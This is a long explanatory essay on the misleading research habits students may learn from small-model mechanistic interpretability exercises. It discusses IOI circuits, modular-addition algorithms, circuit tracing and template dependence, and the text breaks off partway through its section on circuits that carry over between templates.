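# Misleading research habits students acquire from small-model interpretability exercises

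## The exercises, the basic methods and who reports the habits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's weights and internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) produce its behaviour. Most newcomers learn it from coding notebooks, using models small enough to run on a free or rented graphics card. They usually analyse a behaviour that an earlier paper has explained. This is a sensible way to learn the tools, but it may also teach bad research habits, because somebody has chosen the problem, simplified it and found the answer before the student starts.

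Students could plausibly pick up five misleading habits from these exercises: expecting every behaviour to have a clean, readable mechanism, testing an explanation on only one sentence pattern, treating different ways of removing a component as interchangeable, stopping once an explanation fits, and leaving out baselines and controls. Judging whether they pick these up requires knowing what students do in the exercises.

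### Inside a transformer

The language models in these exercises are transformers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back in, so the final vector at a position is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers added there. At the last position, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

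Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers do the writing. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to later ones. One part of the head computes the attention pattern, which sets how much it reads from each earlier position, and a separable part computes what it copies from there. An MLP layer processes the information already at each position, independently of other positions. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is still the standard teaching model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144.

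A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that a researcher claims is responsible for one behaviour. Nothing in the model marks where a circuit begins or ends, so the researcher has to use experiments to argue for the boundary.

### Scoring, patching and ablation

The experiments are easiest to follow on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The model receives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Researchers score the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. In the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a teaching notebook for the TransformerLens software library, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35 on a sentence of this kind, a difference of 2.74. Because probability grows exponentially with the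 logit, Mary is about 15 times as probable as John (70% against 4.5%).

The logit difference depends only on the logits of the two names. In the same example, "the" has a logit of 15.38, just above John's, and the difference would not change if "the" ranked above both names.

The next ingredient is a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is the ordinary one. The corrupted prompt changes one detail so that the right answer flips: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" should end in "John". The student goes on scoring Mary minus John in both cases, so the clean score comes out positive and the corrupted score negative. Over the notebook's eight prompts the averages are 3.55 and −3.55. (The symmetry is no discovery about the model. The corrupted set consists of the same eight prompts in a different order.)

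Activation patching then takes three runs:

1. Run the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and note the score.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the stored clean one, and let the rest of the model carry on from there.

If the answer swings back towards "Mary", the chosen place carried information that matters for the task. Researchers usually put the result on a common scale:

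recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

A recovery of zero means the patch changed nothing, and one means it restored the clean score. A patch that lifted the score from −3.55 to 0 would have a recovery of 3.55/7.10, or one half. Values below zero and above one also occur because components interact. Repeating the patch at every layer and position produces a heatmap, and the bright cells are the places to look next.

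Ablation, the other basic intervention, removes the information a component carries by replacing its activation with zeros, an average or the value from another prompt. The student then measures how much the behaviour degrades.

### The IOI task and its published circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explained how GPT-2 small performs IOI with 26 attention heads in 7 classes. The abstract in the conference listing gives 28 heads, but teaching material usually gives 26.

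On the sentence about the store, the circuit works roughly like this. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write into the stream that the name is a repeat. Induction heads, which depend on previous token heads, contribute the same signal less directly. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) carry the signal from the second "John" to the last word, "to", where it lowers later heads' attention to John. Name mover heads attend from "to" back to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it into the output. Most of the rest of the circuit serves to direct the name movers' attention.

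The remaining two of the seven classes complicate this explanation. Negative name movers make the correct answer less likely, for reasons that are not obvious. Backup name movers take over part of the job when a researcher ablates the main name movers, so ablating one head can make its normal contribution look smaller than it is. Wang and colleagues also did not explain what the MLP layers do or how the heads' individual weights produce their behavior.

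They tested the circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking how closely the remainder reproduced the full model's behaviour, a property known as faithfulness. The replacement activations had to lack the information that the task depends on, so they took them from three-name prompts, which they called the ABC distribution, such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. Susan gave a drink to". No name repeats in these prompts, so there is no single indirect object to find. A head's average activation over them therefore contains little information about which name is the duplicate, or even whether there is one.

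### What a student works through

A typical sequence of exercises has three stages, starting with the induction head, which continues repeated text. Given "Ada Lovelace met Ada", an induction head at the second "Ada" attends to "Lovelace", the token that followed the first one, and raises its score. The usual classroom test feeds the model the same string of random tokens twice and measures how much attention each token in the second copy pays to the token after its first occurrence. Random text has almost no other patterns for the model to use, so induction heads stand out sharply. Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, calls this a superficial test in the notebook because it doesn't check whether the head raises the right token's score.

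IOI comes after induction heads. In arena-in-12-weeks' *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, students identify induction heads in week 3 and reach IOI in week 5. The course is unofficial and built on the notebooks of ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* lists both among the examples of well-understood circuits, which is presumably why both became exercises.

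The third exercise is to study a small network trained on arithmetic or another toy algorithm. Nanda's earlier research used modular addition, in which sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* sets similar problems as a monthly challenge. One uses a network that counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. Solvers get the trained weights, a starter notebook and a description of what the network computes, and have to work out how it does so.

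Not every exercise follows this route. In an older set from Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's interpretability publication, students write the weights of attention heads by hand so that the heads carry out a given algorithm. The mechanism is bound to be clean because the student built it. In one problem from the online textbook *Exercises*, the student runs "The cat sat on the" through GPT-2 small and finds the token that one head attends to most. The textbook prints the solution underneath.

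Much later work returns to the IOI exercise. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes the method behind ARENA's version, which was to pick something concrete, replicate and understand it, and then turn the replication into exercises. The aim was to show people what exploratory analysis of a transformer looks like. Because the exercises come from a finished replication, the writer knows the answers before setting the questions and has already removed the dead ends that students would otherwise meet.

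Nanda's notebook shows how much the student gets in advance. It supplies:

- the task, together with the news that GPT-2 small can do it
- four sentence frames and eight finished prompts, with names that are one token each and sit in matching positions
- the logit difference, already written as a function
- the expected answer, in outline, before the first line of analysis: find the names, find the repeated one, predict the other

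In all four frames, two people go to the shops or the park, and one of them gives something to the other.

The student then splits the final score into each component's direct contribution (direct logit attribution) and finds that almost all of it comes from the attention heads of layer 9. Patching shows that the relevant information stays at the repeated name until about layer 7 and then moves to the final word. Testing heads one at a time picks out early, middle and late groups, which broadly match a diagram from the paper. The student has learned real techniques, but every tool worked and the results agreed with one another, which rarely happens in a research project.

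Nanda writes that he will "skimp on rigour" to reach suggestive evidence quickly, that he is cheating a little because he knows the solution, and that a careful researcher would average over a range of prompts. The notebook's output gives some reason to do so, since the logit difference averages 3.55 but ranges from 1.72 to 5.77 across individual prompts.

The unofficial ARENA course goes further with its warnings. arena-in-12-weeks' *Finding circuits in language models* uses the same eight prompts and describes the usual heatmap before the student makes one, but it also tells students to repeat a result across prompt templates before they name a mechanism. Their written report must give one reason why the result might not hold in a broader experiment. They do not have to run that experiment, so one sentence can meet the requirement.

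### Who says that students have these habits

Surprisingly few people do, at least in print, and they speak on quite different grounds.

Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is the best-placed person to report these habits. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he says he has mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 papers at MATS, a programme in which newcomers write a paper under an experienced researcher. His long guide for people entering the field, updated in September 2025, draws on that experience and lists common mistakes. He uses "mistake" to mean something he often sees and thinks is suboptimal, so the list reflects his judgement as a mentor and is not backed by counts.

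His observations are limited in two ways. The people he supervises have passed a demanding selection process that starts with 12 to 20 hours of independent research, so they don't represent everyone who finishes an IOI notebook. The guide also doesn't trace the mistakes to particular exercises. It warmly recommends ARENA's notebooks, including the one on patching, and advises readers to move on from the basics after a month at most.

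A second kind of evidence comes from researchers who describe their own errors. Wang and colleagues published an informal account of the IOI project alongside the paper. They called their approach "streetlight interpretability" because they had picked a behaviour they expected to be able to explain. They thought the circuit probably differed subtly between templates. They also reported that an early choice of replacement activations had hidden the importance of heads that their explanation relied on. Even full-time researchers made these errors, which shows that they are easy to make, but the account is not evidence that students make them more often or that an exercise is to blame.

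The evidence from other instructors is mostly course material. Northeastern's *Week 1*, from a university course on the subject, sets out concepts, objectives and readings, and the ARENA post is about building exercises. Such material records what a teacher wanted students to do. Even an explicit warning, like the one about templates in the unofficial ARENA course, is only weak evidence that students had been making that mistake, since the writer may have learned of the problem from the research literature.

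That literature is the third kind of evidence, technical papers showing that a shortcut gives wrong answers regardless of who uses it. The evidence is listed by habit below.

| Habit | Reported of students or newcomers | Reported of researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting a clean circuit | Not directly. Nanda sees newcomers still choosing toy-model and circuit projects that he considers played out | Wang and colleagues chose IOI because it looked easy to interpret. Nanda says circuits often proved messier than the first stories about them |
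| Testing on one template | No report. The unofficial ARENA course warns against it | Wang and colleagues averaged over their prompts and did not study how the circuit varies |
| Treating ablation methods as interchangeable | No report | Wang and colleagues' first choice of average hid the effect of heads that mattered |
| Stopping when an explanation fits | Yes. Nanda says novices often become confident before they can recognise a bad idea, and neglect dull explanations | Wang and colleagues' own tests left gaps in their explanation |
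| Leaving out baselines and controls | In part. Nanda calls missing baselines a common mistake, but of "people", not of students in particular | Nanda cites a published method that a random vector later matched |

The fourth habit is the only one that a mentor plainly says novices have, though the evidence for the fifth is nearly as direct. The first three are inferred, because the exercises seldom make students practise the relevant checks and experienced researchers have made the same mistakes. This makes it reasonable to suspect that students have these habits, but a survey of their write-ups would be much better evidence.

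## Expecting every behaviour to have a clean, readable circuit

Modular addition has the cleanest answer of the usual exercises, so it is probably the most likely to leave a student expecting one everywhere. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but failed on most of the others. It got nearly all of the unseen pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump called grokking. The team then analysed the trained network and found that it adds the numbers much as people add hours on a clock.

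### Addition on a clock face

On a 12-hour clock, six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. The network does this kind of sum with angles. For 8 + 6 on the 12-hour clock, the steps are:

1. Turn each number into a point on a circle, with 30° for every hour. 8 sits at 240° and 6 at 180°. The cosine and sine of each angle give the point's coordinates, (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6.
2. Add the angles by multiplying coordinates. School trigonometry gives cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, which here is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5. Likewise, sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°, which is two o'clock.
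3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from that point. 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the far side of the clock, scores −1.

In the trained network, the attention and MLP layers do the multiplying and the output weights do the scoring.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the next-best answer would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The network widens this gap by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and adding up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer one above it about −2.

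The evidence for this account is unusually good. Nanda and colleagues found that the weights leading from the MLP layer to the logits consist almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each circle. Removing those five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. When they replaced the network's logits with the formula's, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth of its original value. A student who starts here could easily come to think that finished interpretability work looks like this.

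### The same sum by another method

Networks can solve even this textbook example in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a standard one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, then a version with its attention fixed to weight the two inputs equally. Both learned to add perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles, but the standard transformer used the method above, called the Clock, while the fixed-attention version used a different method, called the Pizza.

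The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers' points. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of all the pairs that sum to 2 fall on a single line, which runs through the centre from one o'clock to seven o'clock. Every other answer has its own line, so to add two numbers the network only has to find which line their midpoint is on. It doesn't matter which side of the centre the midpoint is on, so the calculation needs absolute values, which an MLP layer can compute easily. The Clock algorithm has to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's, which the network does with attention.

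The two methods give an answer c these scores:

Clock score = cos(angle of a + b − c)

Pizza score = |cos(half the angle between a and b)| × cos(angle of a + b − c)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, on a circle of radius one. It makes the Pizza's confidence depend on how far apart the inputs are, as these four ways of reaching 2 show:

| Sum | Where the midpoint lies | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
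|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | On the rim, at one o'clock | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | Near the rim, towards seven o'clock | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | Halfway out, towards one o'clock | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | At the centre | 1 | 0 |

A single Pizza cannot do the last sum because the midpoint is at the centre, as it is for 9 + 3, where the answer is 0. With 59 numbers on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still cause errors. The trained network makes up for this by combining several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

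A student can't tell the two networks apart by their circles, which look the same. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the logits produced by a single circle, but the Clock formula still accounted for about 75%. Someone who already knew the published answer could mistake this network for a slightly noisy Clock. A quick check is to sort the correct answers' logits by the difference between the two inputs. If the logits depend strongly on the difference, the network is probably not using the Clock.

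Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of its attention the network kept. As they increased it, networks switched rather sharply from Pizza to Clock, and the switch came at higher levels of attention in wider networks. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in near-perfect circles, and only 6.08% of the four-layer networks did. The other arrangements included lines and looping three-dimensional curves, which the team left for later study. Many of the networks counted had artificially weakened attention, so these percentages don't show how likely a standard transformer is to learn each arrangement. They do mean that an explanation of how a network does modular addition needs to specify which network it describes.

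It can be reasonable to expect a clean answer, because the mess may come from the analysis. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies the variants. Multiplication is a clearer case. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had looked much less readable than networks that add, because their weights seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to analysing them with a mathematical tool suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents when each number is written as a power of the same base. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the weights become sparse and the network turns out to be using a clock after all.

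So a student who finds a mess shouldn't conclude straight away that the mechanism is messy. But finding this clock took someone who knew the right mathematics, and for most of what a language model does, nobody has an equivalent formula to try.

### Choosing tasks under the streetlight

Unlike a network trained only to add, GPT-2 small performs many tasks, so a researcher who wants a clean circuit has to look for a behaviour likely to have one. Wang and colleagues chose IOI, their "streetlight" task, for this reason. They expected a task with discrete steps to have discrete components, and they thought a crisp task was more likely to run through one circuit than through a mixture of several. They said that IOI was probably unrepresentative of how easy interpretability is in general. They suspected that most of what language models do consists of many correlations and heuristics (rules of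 thumb that work on some inputs) spread across many components.

The selection probably compounds from there. Researchers pick behaviours that look readable, the ones that turn out to be readable make better papers, and course writers take their exercises from those papers, so students see only the behaviours that pass all three rounds of selection.

What is left is still untidy, as *Interpretability in the Wild* makes plain. Ablating all three name mover heads should have wrecked the behaviour, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers took over. Wang and colleagues identified eight of these backups, and even they didn't form a neat class:

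- four behaved much like the ordinary name movers
- two attended equally to both names and copied both
- one mostly attended to the first "John" and copied that
- one seemed to track the subjects of clauses

The team's guess was that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, had rewarded the model for having spares.

A student who only measured what each head normally writes to the output would miss these backups.

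The two negative name movers are not part of the three-step algorithm that students learn, and removing their contribution makes the model favour the right name more strongly. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

The IOI circuit also contains induction heads in an unfamiliar role. Instead of continuing repeated text, they help pass the position of the first "John" to later heads, and the team didn't work out how. The MLP layers are unexplained too. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing them all left the model unable to do the task.

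The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference with the MLP layers left in place and every head outside the circuit ablated. That is a good result for a language model in 2022, but it falls well short of a formula that outperforms the network. A brief look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, suggested more complexity. A small set of heads again had most of the direct influence on the output, but some of them didn't attend to either name.

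### Larger models

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied the same tools to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, roughly 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied only how the model matches the right answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions. This was another clearly defined task, and they restricted it to six subjects on which the model did especially well.

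The tools did scale. Out of 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the correct letter. Copying the activations of all 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance on the question they came from. One group, the "correct letter" heads, attended to the label of the right answer and copied it to the output. Other components were much cruder. Some heads mostly attended to one fixed letter whatever the answer was, and some MLP layers helped with only one or two letters.

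Lieberum and colleagues then tried to establish which features the correct letter heads attend to. They reduced the signals that steer the heads' attention to three dimensions without losing any performance, and guessed that these encoded something like "the Nth item in a list". If that were the whole explanation, the choice of labels shouldn't matter. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads apparently used both a general representation of list position and something specific to the usual four letters.

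If the team had stopped at A to D, they would have had a clean result to publish. Instead, they called the explanation partial and the results noisy and sometimes contradictory. For example, the two components with the largest direct effect on the answer mattered much less when the team patched them, and nobody had a satisfying explanation for the difference.

Methods have changed in the three years since that study. The best-known newer one is Anthropic's attribution graph, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Individual neurons are hard to read because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. The companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, therefore introduces a replacement model, which substitutes more readable units called features for the MLP layers. Lindsey's team used 30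 million features. For a single prompt, the researchers trace which features activate which others, prune the weak connections and group similar features by hand. They then suppress or activate features in the original model to see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph runs from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and features for "capital" to Austin. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence for an intermediate step. Even here, the two-step route ran alongside a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

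Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they warn that the figure is hard to quantify. The examples in the paper are the successes. Even a satisfying insight is less than a complete circuit, because each graph explains only one prompt and captures a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The features reproduce the original model imperfectly, and the graphs take the attention patterns as given without explaining them. A student who sees only the Dallas diagram won't learn about the success rate or these limits.

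Later work has tried to add the missing attention computation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of features and adds the result to the graphs. In April 2026 Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, announced an update covering circuit tracing with attention. These additions should make the graphs more complete, but they provide little evidence of whether the graphs now work in half of cases rather than a quarter.

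### Nanda's change of view

By 2025, Nanda no longer expected researchers to reverse-engineer language models completely, a large shift from the position his modular addition paper seemed to support. In his view, models have some readable high-level structure and a long tail of heuristics. The Chinchilla heads fit this description well, with a recognisable "pick the Nth label" mechanism and letter-specific heuristics around it.

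He has also stopped recommending toy algorithmic models as research projects, which fits this view. If the hard part of a language model is the long tail, a network trained only on addition is a poor place to study it, because that training is unlikely to produce one.

Looking for structure is reasonable, but it is a mistake to treat the readable part as the whole, or to keep changing the task until one comes out clean and then forget the others. To avoid both, students should list every behaviour they tried, including the abandoned ones, and report the total. For the behaviour they write up, they should also state how much of the model's performance the readable part accounts for, and change one thing that the explanation implies shouldn't matter, as Lieberum's team did with the letters. Finding that recovery drops from full to a third under such a change is much more informative than producing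 another tidy diagram.

### Training models to have compact circuits

The most serious challenge to this pessimism comes from researchers who changed how they train the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and the model has little room to spread a concept across many neurons.

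The models were trained on Python code, and the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. One task is to choose whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Another is to tell whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines what can follow its name. For each task, an automatic procedure searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a fixed level of performance with everything else ablated. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task performance in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well overall.

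Some circuits are tiny. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a single neuron or channel and an edge is a single weight. An IOI head contains nearly 200,000 weights. In the string circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark.

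The circuit that determines whether to close a nested list has 7 nodes and 4 edges. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. In a long list, the same brackets make up a smaller share of the text, so the average can fall too low. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would make the model fail, and they did. Long lists also caused failures in dense models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts a new failure is much more valuable than one that only fits the original examples.

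This is about as close as anyone has come to the clarity of modular addition in a model trained on real text, but the team still picked cases that were likely to be easy to understand. They designed the tasks to be simple and unambiguous, then worked through the three circuits that looked simplest by hand. Each took a researcher about a day, including time spent removing unneeded parts that the automatic search had left in. Only some of the nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data.

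The larger limit is that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. For a model of a given size, increasing sparsity makes the circuits clearer but the predictions worse. Larger models ease this trade-off, but the team had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

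For a student, the comparison with dense models may be the most useful part. The sparse and dense models did the same tasks, but the dense ones needed circuits 16 times larger. How clean a behaviour's circuit is therefore depends heavily on how the model was trained, and the models people use are not trained to be sparse. Gao and colleagues have begun to address this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between their activations, but they describe the results as preliminary.

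## Testing an explanation on one prompt template

Even a compact, readable circuit may explain the model's behavior on only one kind of sentence. This is easy to miss in the IOI exercise because its prompts come from a few templates, which are sentences with slots for different names, places and objects. A student who wants more than the notebook's eight prompts can put other names into one template, such as "When [A] and [B] went to the store, [B] gave a drink to". Twenty names give 380 ordered pairs, so the student can generate a hundred prompts in seconds. A result that holds on all of them looks as if it has passed a hundred separate tests, even though the prompts differ only in their names.

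Averaging over many names removes the effect of any preference GPT-2 small may have for "Mary" over "John" regardless of the sentence. But the rest of the template never changes, so varying the names can't show whether the explanation depends on it. In this template the right answer is always the first name, so a head that copied the first name every time would appear to work perfectly without responding to repetition at all.

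Nanda's notebook avoids this problem by using each frame twice, once with each person as the giver, but the two names still always appear close together near the start. A hundred prompts from one frame sample many names but only one sentence structure.

### Measuring the overlap between two circuits

Researchers can test whether the frame matters by finding a circuit for each frame and comparing the circuits. They usually do this with edges, meaning connections from the output of one attention head or MLP layer to the input of a later one. These are much coarser units than the single weights in the sparse models. GPT-2 small has roughly 30,000 edges.

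The Jaccard index measures how far two sets of edges agree:

Jaccard index = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no edges in common score 0. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 20 have 180 distinct edges in total, so they score 20/180, or about 0.11. A low score can still mean substantial overlap, because two circuits of equal size that share half their edges score only 0.33.

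The score also depends on the size of the circuits, since large ones overlap more by chance. Two random selections of 20% of a model's edges would score about 0.11, the same as in the example, while two of 2.5% would score about 0.013. A score of 0.11 is therefore some evidence of a shared mechanism if the circuits are small, but not if they are large.

### Agreement circuits that fall into two groups

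The most direct test of template dependence comes from Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They used three tasks that often appear in exercises and papers:

- subject-verb agreement, in which "The books on the table" needs a plural verb, with 15 listed frames in a singular and a plural version
- IOI, with seven frames and the two names in either order
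- greater-than, in which "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" needs a number above 45, with a single frame

Their method finds a circuit for one prompt at a time:

1. Pair the prompt with a corrupted version, such as "The book on the table" for "The books on the table", and score the model by how strongly it prefers the right answer to the wrong one.
2. Move the input from the corrupted version to the clean one in 200 small steps. At each step, multiply the change in an edge's activation by the sensitivity of the score to that activation. The total over all the steps is the edge's contribution.
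3. Keep the edges with the largest contributions, up to a fixed number, and discard any that now lead nowhere.
4. Measure the circuit's faithfulness, holding everything outside it at its corrupted values.

The team ran this on 1,000 prompts from a mixture of templates, aiming for circuits large enough to come within 20% of the full model's change on average. They then calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of prompts.

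For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common. Noise can't easily explain this pattern, because if the method produced unreliable circuits from single prompts, overlap would be low within the groups too.

Wu and colleagues don't explain what separates the groups, but their list of frames suggests a possibility. In some frames, such as "The teachers the parent", the noun that governs the verb is the last word. In others it comes earlier, and the model has to remember whether that noun was singular or plural after reading a second noun. The model may well use different parts for these two tasks. A student could test this in an afternoon by sorting the frames by the position of the governing noun.

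The results for the other two tasks are harder to interpret. The IOI circuits had 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the total, and still missed the accuracy target, so many of those edges probably have little to do with the task. The greater-than prompts share one sentence frame, and the "templates" compared there seem to be different starting decades. The circuits for these decades vary gradually and don't form clear groups, but they still suggest that changing what fills a slot can change the circuit too.

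The study compared templates on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, an open model of similar size. It used GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B only to test how much a circuit changes between different samples of prompts from one template.

### Using a circuit on another template

If templates use different circuits, an intervention developed on one may fail on another. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two agreement prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The circuits for these had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.13, which means that they shared about 164 edges. The team then tested each prompt with the other's circuit. The scores are the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one:

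| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The teachers circuit worked fairly well on the senators prompt, but with the senators circuit, the model ranked the wrong verb above the right one on the teachers prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that the senators circuit had the opposite of the intended effect.

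The numbers don't establish that. In this test, everything outside the circuit keeps its values from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. A circuit that did nothing would therefore probably also score below zero, and the comparison doesn't include the corrupted prompt's own score. It is safer to conclude that the circuit failed to transfer in one direction, for one pair of prompts. This shows that transfer isn't guaranteed, but it is little evidence of how often transfer fails.

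The team also tested whether weight-sparse training solves the problem, since a model with few connections might have to use one circuit for every template. They took the sparse and dense models that Gao and colleagues had released and wrote 16 templates for each of two Python tasks: closing a string with the right quotation mark, and predicting what follows "else" or "elif". They compared the sparse and dense models that matched most closely in overall prediction. On the first task, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the dense one. On the second, it was 0.39 in both.

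Among the sparse models, cutting the non-zero weights from 14.8 million to 0.9 million raised the overlap from 0.31 to 0.34 on quotation marks and from 0.36 to 0.45 on "else" and "elif". But the overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, so the sparser models may just be reusing the same components across tasks. Sparsity did not solve the problem, though the problem was milder here than in GPT-2 small. An overlap of 0.37 means that two circuits of equal size share slightly more than half their edges.

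Wu and colleagues go further and conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in endless ways. This doesn't quite follow, because endless templates are a problem only if new ones keep bringing new circuits, and in the clearest case the templates fell into just two groups. If the next thousand templates fell into the same two, a researcher could describe both circuits and be nearly finished. The difficulty, as they acknowledge, is that nobody has a principled way to tell which templates will share a circuit.

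### How averages hide the differences

Wang and colleagues suspected that the IOI circuit differs between templates, partly because the logit difference had a standard deviation of about 40% of its average and they had no good hypothesis for this variation. For an average like the notebook's 3.55, that would be about 1.4. They thought they had probably found the circuit that was most active across their prompts. One of them later suggested that the object might matter too, since a bone could go to a dog but a kiss more plausibly goes to a person. Their experiments did not test either idea, because they all averaged over the full set of prompts.

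A made-up example shows what such an average can conceal. Suppose a model uses head X for one template and head Y for another, and the student tests equal numbers of prompts from each. These are the changes in logit difference when the student ablates each head:

| Ablated head | Template 1 | Template 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Y | 0 | −2 | −1 |

From the last column alone, the student would conclude that the task depends moderately on both heads, although no prompt uses both. The usual faithfulness test won't expose the mistake, because a circuit that contains both X and Y always includes the head that the prompt uses, so it works on every prompt.

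The problem is worse when one template supplies most of the prompts. If 90 of 100 prompts come from template 1, the average effect of ablating Y shrinks to −0.2, and the student will probably leave Y out. The circuit then fails on every prompt from template 2 but still recovers 90% of the overall logit difference, assuming the two templates start with similar scores. A reader can't tell from a pooled figure, such as the IOI circuit's 87%, whether a circuit fails on some templates or recovers 87% on every one. Errors may also cancel. If two templates have equal numbers of prompts, a circuit that scores one logit too high on one and one logit too low on the other will match the full model exactly on average.

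Calculating a separate recovery percentage for every prompt would be the opposite mistake. Wu and colleagues found an agreement prompt on which a 31-edge circuit missed the full model's change in score by 27%, while some larger circuits missed it by about 80 times the size of that change. The larger circuits weren't necessarily worse, because the full model barely distinguished the clean prompt from the corrupted one and the calculation therefore divided by a number close to zero. Wu and colleagues recommend summing the differences over many prompts before dividing. Doing this separately for each template should keep the percentages stable while still showing the variation between templates.

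### Evidence that circuits carry over

Other researchers have found mechanisms that survive a change of wording. The strongest example also concerns subject-verb agreement. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-1b, a larger model in the same family as Pythia-160M. They used 400 pairs of prompts like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" to find a circuit of only 18 neurons and one attention head. The head carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb.

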